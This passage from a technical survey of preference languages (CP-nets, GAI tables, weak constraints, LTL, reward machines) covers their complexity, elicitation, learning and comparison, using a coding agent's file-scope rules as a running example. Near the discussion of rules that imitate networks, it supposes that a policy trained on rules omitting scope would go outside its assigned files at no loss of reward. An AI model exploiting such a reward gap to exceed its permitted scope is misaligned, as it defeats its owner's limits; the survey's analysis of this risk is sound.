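where $x_i$ means that file $i$ passed and $y_i$ that it has a waiver. An author who may join facts only with "and" has to write a separate statement for every way of choosing a pass or a waiver for each file, which again makes $2^{10}$ = 1,024.

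The clause "whatever the rest" shortens a list of preferences the most. Fargier and Mengin consider the single statement that $y$ is better than $\bar{y}$ whatever the values of $n$ other attributes. Without the clause, saying the same thing takes $3^n$ statements, because each other attribute may stay the same, change from yes to no, or change from no to yes. Chaining can't shorten the list, because the original statement never ranks two outcomes with the same value of Y. The coding agent has three attributes besides S, so its owner would have to write 27 statements to put scope first. Ten other attributes would require 59,049 statements, and twenty would require about 3.5 billion.

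Weighted formulas are never much longer than GAI tables, because each table entry can become one formula that names its attribute values. Converting formulas into GAI tables can increase the length exponentially. The rule about ten checks is one formula, but a sum of GAI tables can give the same penalty only if one table covers all eleven attributes. This is because whether the tenth check makes a difference depends jointly on whether the agent marked its work and on the results of the other nine checks.

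### How hard each question is

Researchers classify a question by how the work of answering it grows with the length of the text, on the least favourable inputs:

- **P** contains the questions that a program can answer in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length.
- **NP** contains the yes-or-no questions for which every yes has a short proof that a program can check quickly. An example is whether a set of formulas can all be true at once, where the proof is a suitable assignment of values. A question is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP. No known method answers such a question quickly on every input, and the usual methods may take twice as long for each added attribute.
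- **coNP** is the mirror image of NP, in which every no has a short proof. A single counterexample, for instance, proves that a formula is not always true.
- **PSPACE** contains the questions that a program can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The PSPACE-complete ones are the hardest of these. They are at least as hard as everything in NP, and even a correct yes may have no short proof.

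The table lists results that Fargier and Mengin prove or collect, along with results from Goldsmith and colleagues. A polytree is a graph that has no loops even if you ignore the direction of the arrows. The coding agent's graph is a polytree because its only arrow runs from S to A.

| Question | General statements | CP-nets | Acyclic CP-nets | Polytree CP-nets | Preference trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
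| Is the ordering free of cycles? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete if conditions are formulas | always | always | P |
| Which of two outcomes is better? | PSPACE-complete | NP-hard with full tables, PSPACE-complete if conditions are formulas | NP-hard | P | P |
| Is this outcome unbeaten? | P | P | P | P | P |
| Are two specifications equivalent? | PSPACE-complete | P with full tables | P | P | coNP-hard |

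Checking whether an outcome is unbeaten is easy in all of these languages because a program only has to look for a single improving step. If no statement allows a direct improvement, no chain of improvements can start from that outcome.

Deciding dominance between two outcomes is NP-hard for nets whose graphs can contain undirected loops, even when there is at most one directed path between any two attributes. For example, if the preferences about questions and about records each depend on both S and F, the four arrows form a loop when their direction is ignored.

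Equivalence is hard to check for general statements because it includes comparison as a special case. Adding the statement "$o$ is at least as good as $o'$" to a specification produces an equivalent specification exactly when the original already implied that preference. For CP-nets with full tables, a program can remove every parent that never affects a ranking and then compare the remaining tables row by row. Preference trees with one attribute per node are harder only because their tables use formulas as conditions, and deciding whether two formulas are equivalent is coNP-hard. Checking equivalence for these trees is easy only if authors write the conditions in a standard form.

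Fargier and Mengin also define a class of specifications between the general language and the trees. A specification belongs to this class if some complete preference tree, with at most $k$ attributes per node, agrees with everything the specification implies. The coding agent's five rows belong to it with $k=1$, since the tree with scope at the root agreed with all of them. If such a tree exists, the rules don't contradict one another, and a program can quickly sort any list of outcomes without placing an outcome below one it beats. However, the tree can be very large, and deciding whether one exists is coNP-complete.

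### Why comparing two outcomes can be as hard as planning

An improving chain of flips works like a plan. A planning problem in the standard notation, STRIPS, has a starting state, a goal and a list of actions, each with conditions for using it and effects on the state. Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel from a locked room. It can pick up a key at any time, open the door if it has the key, and take the parcel if the door is open. With K for having the key, D for an open door and P for having the parcel, the three actions turn into three preference rules:

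$$\top : k \succ \bar{k} \qquad\qquad k : d \succ \bar{d} \qquad\qquad d : p \succ \bar{p}$$

The robot's plan, read from right to left, is a chain of improving flips:

$$kdp \;\succ\; kd\bar{p} \;\succ\; k\bar{d}\bar{p} \;\succ\; \bar{k}\bar{d}\bar{p}$$

A plan exists exactly if the rules rank $kdp$ above $\bar{k}\bar{d}\bar{p}$.

Boutilier and colleagues had used this similarity to turn dominance queries into planning problems. Goldsmith and colleagues proved that dominance queries are hard by doing the reverse, turning arbitrary planning problems into dominance queries. A program that answered every dominance query quickly could therefore solve every planning problem quickly, and deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete.

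Each action in the parcel example changes only one fact, as a flip does. Goldsmith and colleagues replace an action that has $q$ effects with $2q+1$ smaller actions, which mark the original action as under way, produce its effects one at a time and then mark it as complete. No other action can start while one is under way. Moving a parcel from one room to another has two effects, so it becomes five smaller actions.

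Actions can also lead back to an earlier state, and the matching preference rules would then make an outcome better than itself. To prevent this, the translation adds a counter of $n$ extra yes-or-no attributes that hold a binary number. Every action raises the number by one, and no action is possible once it reaches $2^n-1$. The number only rises, so no state can recur, and dominance remains PSPACE-complete even for CP-nets that contain no contradiction. Chains can also be very long, since a counter with twenty binary digits takes 1,048,575 increments to reach its maximum.

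A CP-net must rank both values of every attribute in every situation, whereas a planning problem often allows no change. Goldsmith and colleagues therefore give each attribute $x_i$ a partner $y_i$, whose value is always the preferred value of $x_i$. When all the pairs match, $y_i$ can flip only where the original rules would have let $x_i$ flip, and $x_i$ then flips to match, so each step of the original chain becomes two.

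This last construction explains why the table has two entries for comparison in CP-nets. Each $y_i$ depends on all the other attributes, so for twenty original attributes its full table would have $2^{39}$, or about 550 billion, rows. The rules stay short if their conditions are written as formulas. If they are written out as full tables, they are so long that the proof no longer applies, which leaves only the weaker result that comparison is NP-hard. A drawback of formulas is that checking whether a set of such rules gives exactly one ranking for every case is coNP-complete.

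Finding the best outcome of an acyclic CP-net needs no such search, because it doesn't require finding a route to a particular outcome. Boutilier and colleagues' pass from parents to children looks up one row per attribute, so twenty attributes take twenty steps. If the graph has cycles, even deciding whether an unbeaten outcome exists is NP-complete.

### Numbers reverse the difficulty

With GAI tables or weighted formulas, comparing two outcomes takes only two sums, but finding the best outcome is NP-hard. Both languages can represent any set of conditions of the form "$x$ or $y$ or not $z$" by adding one penalty point for each violated condition. The lowest possible total is zero exactly when all the conditions can be true at once, and deciding that is NP-hard. In a GAI network each condition becomes a table with eight entries, so the problem is NP-hard even when every table is small.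 Variable elimination avoids this difficulty only when the tables overlap in a way that keeps the temporary tables small.

Two sets of GAI tables can be equivalent because they give every outcome the same total, or only because they rank outcomes the same way. A program can check for equal totals quickly by subtracting one set from the other and testing whether each interaction between attributes cancels. Checking for equal rankings is coNP-hard. For example, if an owner raises the points for finishing from 2 to 2.5, the ranking changes only if two outcomes have totals close enough for the edit to reverse their order or break a tie. Finding such a pair among billions of outcomes can be as hard as finding a best outcome.

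An answer set solver has to find out which outcomes are possible before it can rank them. Deciding whether a program of ordinary rules has an answer set is NP-complete. Brik and Remmel show that, in their preference language, checking whether a given answer set is a preferred one is coNP-complete, because a single better answer set proves that it is not. The same check is also coNP-complete for ordered disjunction.

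An audit may combine the two tasks, for instance by asking whether any preferred answer set contains `left`. The solver must then find an answer set that contains `left` and prove that no other answer set is preferred to it. Gebser and colleagues explain that when answer sets are compared by subsets or by several criteria at once, such questions rise to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class above NP and coNP.

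Summed integer penalties are easier to minimize. As Brik and Remmel point out for weak constraints, a solver can repeatedly halve the range that contains the lowest total. The coding agent's six penalties give totals from 0 to 17, so five yes-or-no searches are enough.

### What training needs and what an audit needs

During training, the policy model proposes the outputs, so nobody has to compute the best outcome. The trainer needs only a score for each output or a comparison of each pair. Suppose the policy model makes eight attempts at each of 10,000 tasks. If the preference language uses numerical scores, a program computes 80,000 totals, one for each attempt. With a CP-net, each group of eight attempts contains 28 pairs, and each pair may need a dominance query in both directions, for a total of up to 560,000 queries.

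Many of those queries would also end without a preference, because the agent's five rows leave 46 of the 120 pairs incomparable. The trainer has to skip these pairs or give them no reward difference. Showing that two outcomes are incomparable is PSPACE-complete, even for consistent CP-nets, because a program has to rule out every chain in both directions.

Audits are less frequent and can take longer, but they involve broader questions. After an edit, a reviewer wants to know whether the new specification is equivalent to the old one and, if not, where they differ. The reviewer may also want to find the worst outcome that the specification still ranks above some acceptable one.

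When a language gives outcomes numerical scores, two searches can settle the second question for a whole class of outcomes. To verify that scope always comes first, a program finds the lowest-scoring outcome in which the agent stays within its files and the highest-scoring one in which it leaves. In the owner's original GAI tables, these scores are 7 and 6, so every outcome in which the agent stays scores higher than every outcome in which it leaves. With twenty yes-or-no attributes, the two searches replace about 275 billion pairwise comparisons. Each search is an optimisation problem and may be hard to solve, but the reviewer needs only two after each edit.

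Preference trees also make it easy to count the outcomes that rank above a given one. In the coding agent's tree, for example, 10 outcomes rank above the one in which the agent asks before going outside its files and finishes the task but keeps no record. These are the 8 outcomes in which it stays inside its files and the 2 in which it goes outside them after asking and keeps a record. A program can compute this number by walking down one branch and adding at most one term per node. Fargier and Mengin show that computing the same count for one-attribute statements is PSPACE-hard in general.

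### What worst-case results leave open

A proof of hardness shows that some inputs become difficult as the number of attributes grows, but none of these results gives a running time for a particular specification. The inputs in the planning proof contain binary counters and paired attributes that no owner would write. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 1,024 outcomes and only 5,120 pairs that differ in one attribute, so a program can build the whole graph of flips and follow every chain.

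A system can also store the answers. Knowledge compilation, for example, translates a specification in advance into a larger form that answers queries quickly. For ten attributes, a table with one bit for each ordered pair of outcomes takes about 131 kilobytes, and every dominance query becomes a lookup. The table would take 137 gigabytes for twenty attributes, which is awkward but possible, and 144 million gigabytes for thirty, so at that size the structure of the graph matters a great deal.

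A result of "P" can also mislead, by making a language look easier to use than it is, because running time is measured relative to the length of the written preferences. If one attribute of a CP-net has twenty parents, a program may be fast relative to the size of its million-row table, but somebody still has to produce that table.

Authors can also settle for an easier question, which is to find one of two outcomes that the other does not beat. A program can do this quickly for any two outcomes of an acyclic CP-net. The result isn't enough for a training reward, because the outcome it finds may be better than the other or merely incomparable with it.

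### When the order of events matters

All these languages rank outcomes only by the attributes they include. Suppose that in two attempts the agent asks a person, goes outside its files, finishes the task and records its changes. In one attempt it corrects a comment in a shared file, and in the other it deletes a customer database. Both attempts have the outcome $\bar{s}afr$, so every specification over these four attributes treats them as identical, however expressive its language. A learned reward model might score the two attempts differently, but the owner of a written specification has to add an attribute for the deletion, which doubles the number of outcomes.

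The attributes also omit the order in which things happened. An agent that leaves its files and asks afterwards has the same values of S and A as one that asks first. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express the difference. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, describe it as the standard language for specifying systems that keep reacting to events. Its formulas describe a sequence of steps, and each step has a set of facts that hold at that point. Besides "not" and "or", LTL has two basic operators:

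- $\mathbf{X}\,\varphi$ ("next") is true if there is a next step and $\varphi$ holds there.
- $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ ("until") is true if $\psi$ holds now or at some later step and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that.

Authors also use abbreviations, such as $\mathbf{F}$ for "eventually", $\mathbf{G}$ for "always" and $\mathbf{W}$ for a weaker "until" that is also true if $\varphi$ holds to the end and $\psi$ never happens. The owner's rule about asking first becomes

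$$\neg\textit{leaves}\;\;\mathbf{W}\;\;\textit{asks}$$

An attempt with the steps "asks, leaves, finishes" satisfies the formula, but "leaves, asks, finishes" violates it because the agent leaves before asking. An attempt in which the agent never leaves satisfies the formula even if the agent never asks.

LTL originally described infinite sequences. The definitions above are the version for finite sequences, which AI applications increasingly use. The formula $\mathbf{G}(\textit{edits}\rightarrow\mathbf{X}\,\textit{records})$ requires a record in the step after every edit. It is therefore false for any attempt that ends with an edit, since no next step exists. Neider and Roy call writing such specifications by hand tedious and error-prone.

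A temporal formula is only true or false, so it doesn't rank attempts by itself. But its truth value can serve as an attribute in any of the other languages. The owner of the coding agent could replace "asks a person first" with this formula and keep the same penalty of 4 for violating it.

A reward machine turns such conditions directly into a training signal. It consists of a few states and a list of transitions between them. As events happen, the machine moves from state to state and pays a reward or charges a penalty for each move. For leaving with or without a question, the owner could write:

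| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| not asked | asks | asked | 0 |
| not asked | leaves | outside | −10 |
| asked | leaves | outside | −6 |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged and gives no reward. The figures combine the penalty of 6 for leaving with the penalty of 4 for not asking. Because the machine applies the penalty when the agent leaves, the learning algorithm gets better information about which action caused the penalty than it would from a single score at the end.

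The state is the machine's only memory of the past, so rules that depend on many earlier events need many states. If the agent must get separate permission for each of ten outside files, the machine needs a state for each of the 1,024 sets of files a person may already have approved. A program can translate any LTL formula over finite sequences into such a machine, but a short formula may produce a very large machine.

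### Which language suits which job

An acyclic CP-net suits an owner who wants a program to fill in good defaults around choices somebody has already made, as in the medical record viewer. It also lets an owner record some preferences without committing to others. If the program must also compare outcomes, it helps to keep the graph a polytree, or the attributes few enough to list the outcomes.

Tables of numbers or penalties are better for scoring large numbers of attempts. GAI tables work well as long as only two or three attributes affect one another at a time, and weighted formulas are shorter when a rule has a long condition. An owner who wants one concern to override all others should use a priority level or put that concern at the root of a preference tree, because a large weight can lose its effect when somebody edits another number. ASP is worth its extra complexity when attribute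 values must be derived from raw facts such as an edit log. If the order of events matters, the author can add a temporal formula as an attribute or use a reward machine.

An owner can also keep a specification in one language and train with another. For the coding agent, the five rows and "$s$ over $\bar{s}$ whatever the rest" would be a good record of what the owner has decided. They settle 102 pairs and leave 18 open. For training, the owner could use the weak constraints that put scope at level 2. A program can list all 120 pairs and confirm that the constraints agree with the specification on all 102 pairs it settles. It can then show the owner the other 18, of which the constraints rank 16 and tie 2. In one of the 16, the agent stays within its files in both outcomes, and the constraints rank a missing record above a needless question.

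## Obtaining the preferences from people, choices or a trained network

A coding agent's owner often knows only part of what to write. They may be sure that leaving the files without asking is worse than leaving them after asking, but not know by how many points. Most people also won't fill in several hundred table entries by hand. Programs can get the missing preferences by questioning the owner, observing choices, or imitating a network that already predicts those choices.

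### Questions about a few attributes at a time

People have trouble comparing outcomes with more than five or six attributes, so Braziunas and Boutilier ask about one GAI table at a time where they can. For example, a question about the agent's table over S and A has to fix R, which belongs to a neighbouring table, at a value such as "keeps a record". The question can leave out F because Braziunas and Boutilier proved that once the attributes in neighbouring tables are fixed, no other attribute can change how strongly a person prefers one entry to another.

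Their questions take four forms, all with yes-or-no answers:

- A local comparison sets two entries of one table against each other: "If the agent keeps a record, is leaving after a question better than staying and asking needlessly?"
- A local bound sets an entry against a gamble: "If the agent keeps a record, would you rather it left after a question, or take a 30% chance that it stays without asking and a 70% chance that it leaves without asking?" A yes puts the entry for $\bar{s}a$ at 0.3 or more on the table's scale from 0 to 1.
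- An anchor comparison sets two complete outcomes against each other, which shows how the tables compare in importance.
- An anchor bound sets a complete outcome against a gamble between the best and the worst outcome.

Complete outcomes are harder to judge, but the program needs utilities for at most two complete outcomes per table, the same number a plain additive model needs per attribute.

### Choosing the question that limits the loss

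A program doesn't need every number before it can give good advice. Let $U$ be the set of all utility functions that fit the owner's answers so far. The maximum regret of an outcome $x$ is the most the owner could lose by accepting it instead of the best alternative:

$$\mathrm{MR}(x)=\max_{x'}\,\max_{u\in U}\,\big[u(x')-u(x)\big]$$

The minimax regret rule recommends the outcome whose worst possible loss is smallest. If that loss is still too large, the program asks another question.

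Suppose that the coding agent cannot finish inside its files and that earlier answers have settled all but two of its numbers. The entry for leaving after a question, $v$, is between 2 and 6, and the points for finishing, $w$, are between 0 and 10. Stopping with a record scores 10. Asking, leaving, finishing and keeping a record scores $v+w$, which is between 2 and 16. Stopping could therefore lose the owner up to 6 points, and leaving could lose up to 8, so the program recommends stopping for now.

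Braziunas and Boutilier choose a question by considering only the numbers that affect the recommended outcome and its strongest rival. For each number, they estimate how much regret could fall if an answer halved its range. Here $w$ has a range of 10 and $v$ a range of 4, so the program asks whether $w$ is at least 5. It can present this as a choice between complete outcomes, all of which include keeping a record. In one option, the agent leaves without asking and finishes, which is worth $w$. The other option is a gamble worth 5, in which the agent asks nobody, doesn't finish, and is equally likely to have stayed or left.

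| Largest possible loss from | Before the question | If $w$ is at least 5 | If $w$ is below 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stopping | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| asking and leaving | 8 | 3 | 8 |

After a yes, the program recommends leaving, with a loss of at most 3, and after a no it recommends stopping, with a loss of at most 1. Asking whether $v$ is at least 4 would have been worse, because after a yes even the safest recommendation could have lost as much as 6. The owner of the original tables, for whom $w$ is 2, answers no. The program then asks whether $w$ is at least 2.5, and another no confirms the recommendation to stop, because leaving can no longer score more than 8.5.

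Braziunas and Boutilier tested the method on a car rental problem with 26 attributes and about 62 billion possible cars, described by 13 tables with 378 numbers. Averaged over 20 simulated customers, the largest possible loss fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, and the program updated its recommendation in about a second after each answer. Questions about single tables were enough to achieve this, but reducing the loss to zero also required questions about complete outcomes. Local comparisons, the easiest questions to answer, helped most in the first ten questions or so. In a second test, on a database of 186 apartments, the loss also fell sharply at first.

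If a program can assign probabilities to the unknown numbers, it can instead choose the question with the greatest expected benefit. On the same car problem, Braziunas and Boutilier found that 50 questions chosen this way at least halved the loss from imperfect recommendations, while 100 questions chosen at random reduced it by at most a fifth.

Real owners will sometimes misread questions, which the simulated customers in these tests never did. The probabilistic method cannot detect these mistakes because it never asks a question whose answer could contradict an earlier one. Both methods also require someone to decide beforehand which attributes share a table.

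The program stops asking questions once one decision is settled, which is a further problem for an owner who wants a training reward. The two answers above do not determine whether, outside the files, asking without finishing is better than finishing without asking, and a trainer might have to compare such attempts thousands of times. The owner therefore must keep answering questions until the program can rank all the kinds of attempt that are likely to occur.

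### Learning a CP-net from single changes

Each row of a CP-net ranks pairs of outcomes that differ in one attribute, which researchers call swaps. An owner could specify the whole net for the coding agent by answering all 32 swap questions. Twenty attributes would require more than ten million answers, so a program has to guess most of them and look for its mistakes.

The program can begin by assuming that no attribute has parents, which takes one question per attribute. Suppose it asks these four questions about an agent that otherwise does everything right. The owner says it is better for the agent not to ask, and the program concludes that this is always so. When it shows the owner this draft, the owner objects: "If it left its files, failed and kept no record, I would rather it had asked."

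The two cases differ in S, F and R, and the program must find out which of them reversed the preference. It asks the owner about an intermediate case, in which the agent leaves its files but finishes and keeps a record. The owner again wants the agent to ask, so S alone is enough to reverse the preference, and the program draws the arrow from S to A. Each such query halves the number of attributes that could be responsible, so ten queries are enough even with a thousand attributes.

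*Learning Conditional Preference Networks* (Koriche and Zanuttini, 2010) proves that when the learner uses both objections and follow-up questions, the number of questions grows in proportion to the length of the finished net but only logarithmically with the number of attributes. Objections alone are not enough to learn acyclic CP-nets efficiently, even if every objection is a swap.

The weakness of this method is that somebody has to notice errors in the draft. Under the earlier rule, the agent may mark its work as ready only if it has passed ten checks. The preference about marking changes in only one of the 1,024 combinations of check results, so an owner who tested the draft on random combinations would need about 710 of them for an even chance of finding the exception.

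Wrong answers make the search unreliable. If an owner answers one question in ten incorrectly, the chance of answering ten halving questions correctly is 35%. An error can make the program add an irrelevant attribute as a parent, which doubles the length of the table. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises the chance to 92% but requires 50 questions. This works only if the errors are independent, but a person who misunderstands a question will probably misunderstand it every time.

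A surprising answer may be a slip or a real exception. A program that accepts every answer fills its tables with slips, but discarding the surprising ones may delete the exception that the owner cares about most.

Learning from ordinary choices is harder still, because the options usually differ in several attributes. The program has to answer a dominance query to check whether a draft net explains such a choice. If the net leaves the two options incomparable, the choice is consistent with the net but not predicted by it.

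### Inferring weights from behaviour

Observation takes none of the owner's time, but a person who always takes the best option does not reveal how they rank the others. Someone could watch a careful engineer work only in the right files for a year and still not know what the engineer would do if the job could not be finished there. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines comparisons with observed behaviour.

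One method starts from a list of named values and assumes that everyone agrees on what they mean. It learns how far each action serves each value by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to comparisons that state which course of action is better and by how much. It then looks for the weights on the values that would make a particular person's behaviour the best available.

In one test with simulated agents, firefighters in a burning high-rise balanced professionalism against proximity, which here means saving as many people as possible even at great risk. From 10,000 comparisons, the program learned the two values well enough to rank new courses of action correctly about 99% of the time. It then recovered the weights each firefighter gave the two values to within 0.002.

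The second test used a map of 714 road segments in Shanghai and drivers who cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The program reproduced every driver's routes exactly but sometimes learned the wrong weights. For a driver whose true weights were 0, 0.33 and 0.67, it learned 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fuel use and travel time tend to rise and fall together on this map, so different weights can lead to the same routes.

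Anyone who read the learned weights would wrongly think this driver cared about fuel. The mistake mattered little on this map, although the program misranked 5% of randomly chosen pairs of journeys. It would matter more in a city where the fastest route burned the most fuel. A weight on a named value is easy to read, but observed behaviour determines it only where the values conflict.

The programs also had the advantage of learning from the simulated agents' exact decision rules, whereas someone observing real people would have only a limited number of journeys to learn from. How well the method works with human behaviour is still unknown.

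*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to whole populations. Its program learns one shared meaning for each value and sorts people into groups that weight the values differently. It scores the result partly by how well each group's weights predict its members' comparisons, and partly by how much the groups differ.

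### Learning weak constraints from ordered pairs

ILASP (Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs) learns ASP rules from examples. To learn preferences, it needs a description of the outcomes, a list of the forms that a weak constraint may take, and pairs of outcomes ranked by preference. Each pair can carry a penalty that applies if the learned constraints order it wrongly. ILASP searches for the set of constraints with the lowest total of length plus penalties, so it can ignore a few odd answers if explaining them would take too many rules.

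Suppose the coding agent's owner supplies three pairs:

$$s\bar{a}\bar{f}r \succ \bar{s}afr \qquad \bar{s}afr \succ \bar{s}\bar{a}fr \qquad s\bar{a}fr \succ s\bar{a}\bar{f}r$$

The first says that stopping is better than asking and leaving, the next that leaving is better after a question than without one, and the last that finishing inside the files is better than not finishing. Three short constraints reproduce all of them:

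```
:~ not stays.      [1@2, leaves]
:~ not asks.       [1@1, unasked]
:~ not finishes.   [1@1, unfinished]
```

No shorter list fits the three pairs, but the middle line is wrong because it also penalises an agent that stays inside its files and asks no needless questions, which is what the owner wants. None of the three pairs contained a needless question, so a learner that prefers short rules left out the condition `not stays`. One more pair, $s\bar{a}fr \succ safr$, would rule this list out. The owner can find such a mistake by reading the constraints.

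### Rules that imitate a trained network

The ordered pairs can also come from a neural network. In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) used ILASP to write weak constraints that imitate networks trained on people's food preferences. They took 100 popular recipes from an Italian cookery website and grouped the 277 ingredients into 36 classes and 12 broader ones. Each of 54 people sorted 21 recipes in three overlapping lists of ten. The lists yielded 210 pairs per person, or 11,340 in all, and the researchers labelled a pair "uncertain" if the lists did not establish its order.

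Researchers trained a small network for each person, and the networks averaged 83% accuracy on pairs not used in training. They then used the networks to label new pairs and ran ILASP on the labels, with a limit of five constraints. The results cover only the ten people with the most accurate networks.

ILASP slows sharply as the number of features grows, so the researchers also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the original features with fewer mixtures of them that preserve most of the variation in the data. One version used the mixtures only to decide which 15 of the 48 features to keep, and another gave ILASP the mixtures themselves.

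| Features given to ILASP | Agreement with the network, 105 training pairs | Time | Agreement with the network, 190 training pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71.6% | 1 h 42 min | 65.0% | 6 h 10 min |
| 15 selected with PCA | 73.7% | 16 min | 65.8% | 1 h 53 min |
| 10 mixtures from PCA | 72.4% | 13 s | 69.3% | 25 s |

Using mixtures of features saves the most time but makes the rules harder to understand. A rule about a mixture of difficulty, cheese and frying time means little until someone translates it back into ordinary features. With 105 pairs, ILASP also learned fewer than two constraints on average from the mixtures, compared with five from the original features. Selecting features with PCA saves less time but produces rules that people can read.

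Agreement of about 70% is too low for a specification meant to replace the network. If a network matches a person on 83% of pairs and the rules match the network on 72% of the same pairs, the rules might match the person on as few as 55%. Fossemò and colleagues also ran ILASP directly on 157 of each person's own comparisons. With selected features, it predicted 77.5% of the remaining 53 correctly, although the search took about 43 hours. The test pairs were different, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but an owner who still has the original comparisons has little reason to extract the rules from a network instead.

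Rules for a small region were much more faithful. The researchers made many slight alterations to a single pair of recipes and used ILASP to find rules that explain the network's answers to these variants. With the smallest alterations, the rules' agreement with the network reached 98%, usually with one constraint. This is partly because the network often gives nearly all such close variants the same answer, so there is little to explain. Those figures exclude the 5–10% of cases in which ILASP returned no rule.

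Even if rules match a network on all 105 randomly chosen pairs, they could still disagree with it on almost 3% of pairs chosen in the same way, and that estimate doesn't apply to pairs chosen differently. The larger training set in the table produced worse rules than the smaller one. Fossemò and colleagues suspect that its pairs happened to be less like the networks' training data, so the networks labelled them less reliably.

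Training a policy model systematically changes the behaviour being sampled. Suppose the coding agent goes outside its assigned files in only 1% of the sampled pairs. Rules that don't mention scope can match the network on the other 99%. A policy model trained on those rules would lose no reward by going outside its files, so it might do so often, and the agreement figure would no longer be a useful guide to its behaviour.

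### Turning comparisons into written criteria

ILASP needs somebody to supply the attributes. A language model can propose them by reading two responses and suggesting why a person preferred one. Inverse Constitutional AI (Findeis et al., 2024) uses a language model to look for a short list of principles from which a model can reconstruct people's original choices.

Xie and colleagues developed a related method, also called Auto-Rubric. For each comparison, a language model drafts criteria that might explain the choice. A judge, also a language model, then uses the criteria to choose between the same two responses. If the judge picks the wrong one, the first model revises the criteria, up to ten times. After three to five rounds, more than 90% of the drafts explained their comparison.

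The drafts overlap heavily, so the next step is to select a varied subset. The program turns each criterion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and stores these lists as the columns of a matrix $E_R$. It then looks for a set $R$ with a high coding rate:

$$C(R)=\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Big(I+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2|R|}\,E_R^{\top}E_R\Big)$$

The formula gives a higher value to criteria that point in different directions. With the paper's setting of $\varepsilon=0.5$ and columns of length one, a single criterion gives a determinant of 5. Adding an exact copy leaves it at 5, while adding an unrelated criterion raises it to 9. The program keeps adding the criterion with the largest gain and stops when new ones contribute almost nothing. In the main experiment, it stopped after 70 comparisons with about 60 criteria, then sorted them under five headings.

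The table gives the judges' average accuracy on four benchmarks, as Xie and colleagues measured it:

| Judge | No written criteria | Inverse Constitutional AI | Auto-Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8% | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.5% | 83.5% | 86.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 86.3% | 87.8% | 88.9% |

A conventional reward model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million comparisons averaged 82.0%, less than the same base model with Auto-Rubric's criteria. But the best reward model in the study, built on a Llama model of similar size, scored 90.9%, higher than every judge.

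Xie and colleagues describe going from 26 million comparisons to 70 as a roughly 370,000-fold reduction, but this figure excludes what the judge had already learned in training. Without any criteria, the smallest judge scored within 0.2 points of the reward model trained on 26 million pairs, and the criteria added 2.8 points. Most of the preference is still in the judge's weights, and the same criteria give different results with different judges. The written criteria are therefore only part of the objective, whereas a CP-net or a set of penalties determines the ranking by itself once the attribute values are known.

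A method like this also cannot list a concern that never came up in the comparisons. If the coding agent leaves its files in 1% of all comparisons, a random sample of 70 has about an even chance of containing no such case. Like a reward model, the method can also pick up a feature that merely accompanies the preferred answers, such as length. An owner should check the finished list for missing concerns as well as wrong ones.

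### Letting a language model answer for the owner

A language model can also answer the elicitation questions on the owner's behalf. Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this for university course allocation in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*. Students care about combinations of courses, so a good allocation may require many comparisons of whole schedules. The researchers report that having a language model do these comparisons for students made the allocation up to 20% more efficient.

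The saving depends on the model answering only questions the student or owner has decided. Elicitation methods make this difficult because few accept "I have no view" as an answer. Braziunas and Boutilier's questions allow only yes or no. The data format of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues can record a preference for either option or indifference between them, but not indecision. In the recipe study, the learned constraints can represent an uncertain pair only by giving both recipes the same penalty, which marks them as equally good. All these methods turn incomparable outcomes into ties or preferences.

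A guessed preference can undo the protection that minimax regret offers. In the earlier example, suppose a proxy replies that finishing is worth at least 5 points because that sounds like something an owner would say. The program then recommends that the agent ask and leave, and calculates a maximum loss of 3 points. For the owner of the original tables, leaving scores 6 and stopping scores 10, so the real loss is 4. The calculation is correct, but it uses a preference that the owner never had.

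An owner can check whether a model used as a proxy has this habit before relying on it. For the coding agent, the owner could give the model the five CP-net rows in plain English and ask about all 120 pairs of outcomes, with four possible replies: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or the rows do not settle it. The right reply is known for every pair. The rows settle 74 pairs and leave 46 open, so a model that always picks a winner can score at most 62%. Consistent answers are not evidence of a real preference, since a model may always favour $\bar{s}afr$ over $s\bar{a}\bar{f}r$ although nothing in the rows supports that choice.

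It would be safer to have a program work out which comparisons follow from the owner's statements and to use the language model only to phrase the open questions. The owner should not have to answer these questions pair by pair. Asking whether scope always comes first, regardless of the other factors, could settle 28 of the 46.

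## Comparing one specification with another and combining several

A coding agent often has more than one set of preferences to follow. The company that owns it has rules, each user has habits, and the people who write the rules may disagree with each other. Somebody has to decide how far a user may depart from the company's specification, and how to turn several people's specifications into one.

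### Measuring the distance between two CP-nets

In *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018), Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and Venable suggest writing the user's preferences as one CP-net and the ethical priorities as another, and letting the agent follow the user only if the two nets are close enough. The priorities can also come from laws or safety regulations.

The distance, which the same researchers define in *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018), compares the orderings that the nets imply. It extends Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs that two complete rankings put in opposite orders, to nets that leave some pairs incomparable:

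$$d=\frac{\text{pairs ranked in opposite orders}+p\cdot\text{pairs that only one net ranks}}{\text{pairs that at least one net ranks}}$$

The penalty $p$ is at least 0.5 and less than 1. Two nets that rank a pair in opposite orders differ by 1 on that pair. A net that leaves the pair open differs from each of them by $p$, and these two differences must add up to at least 1, so $p$ can't be lower than 0.5.

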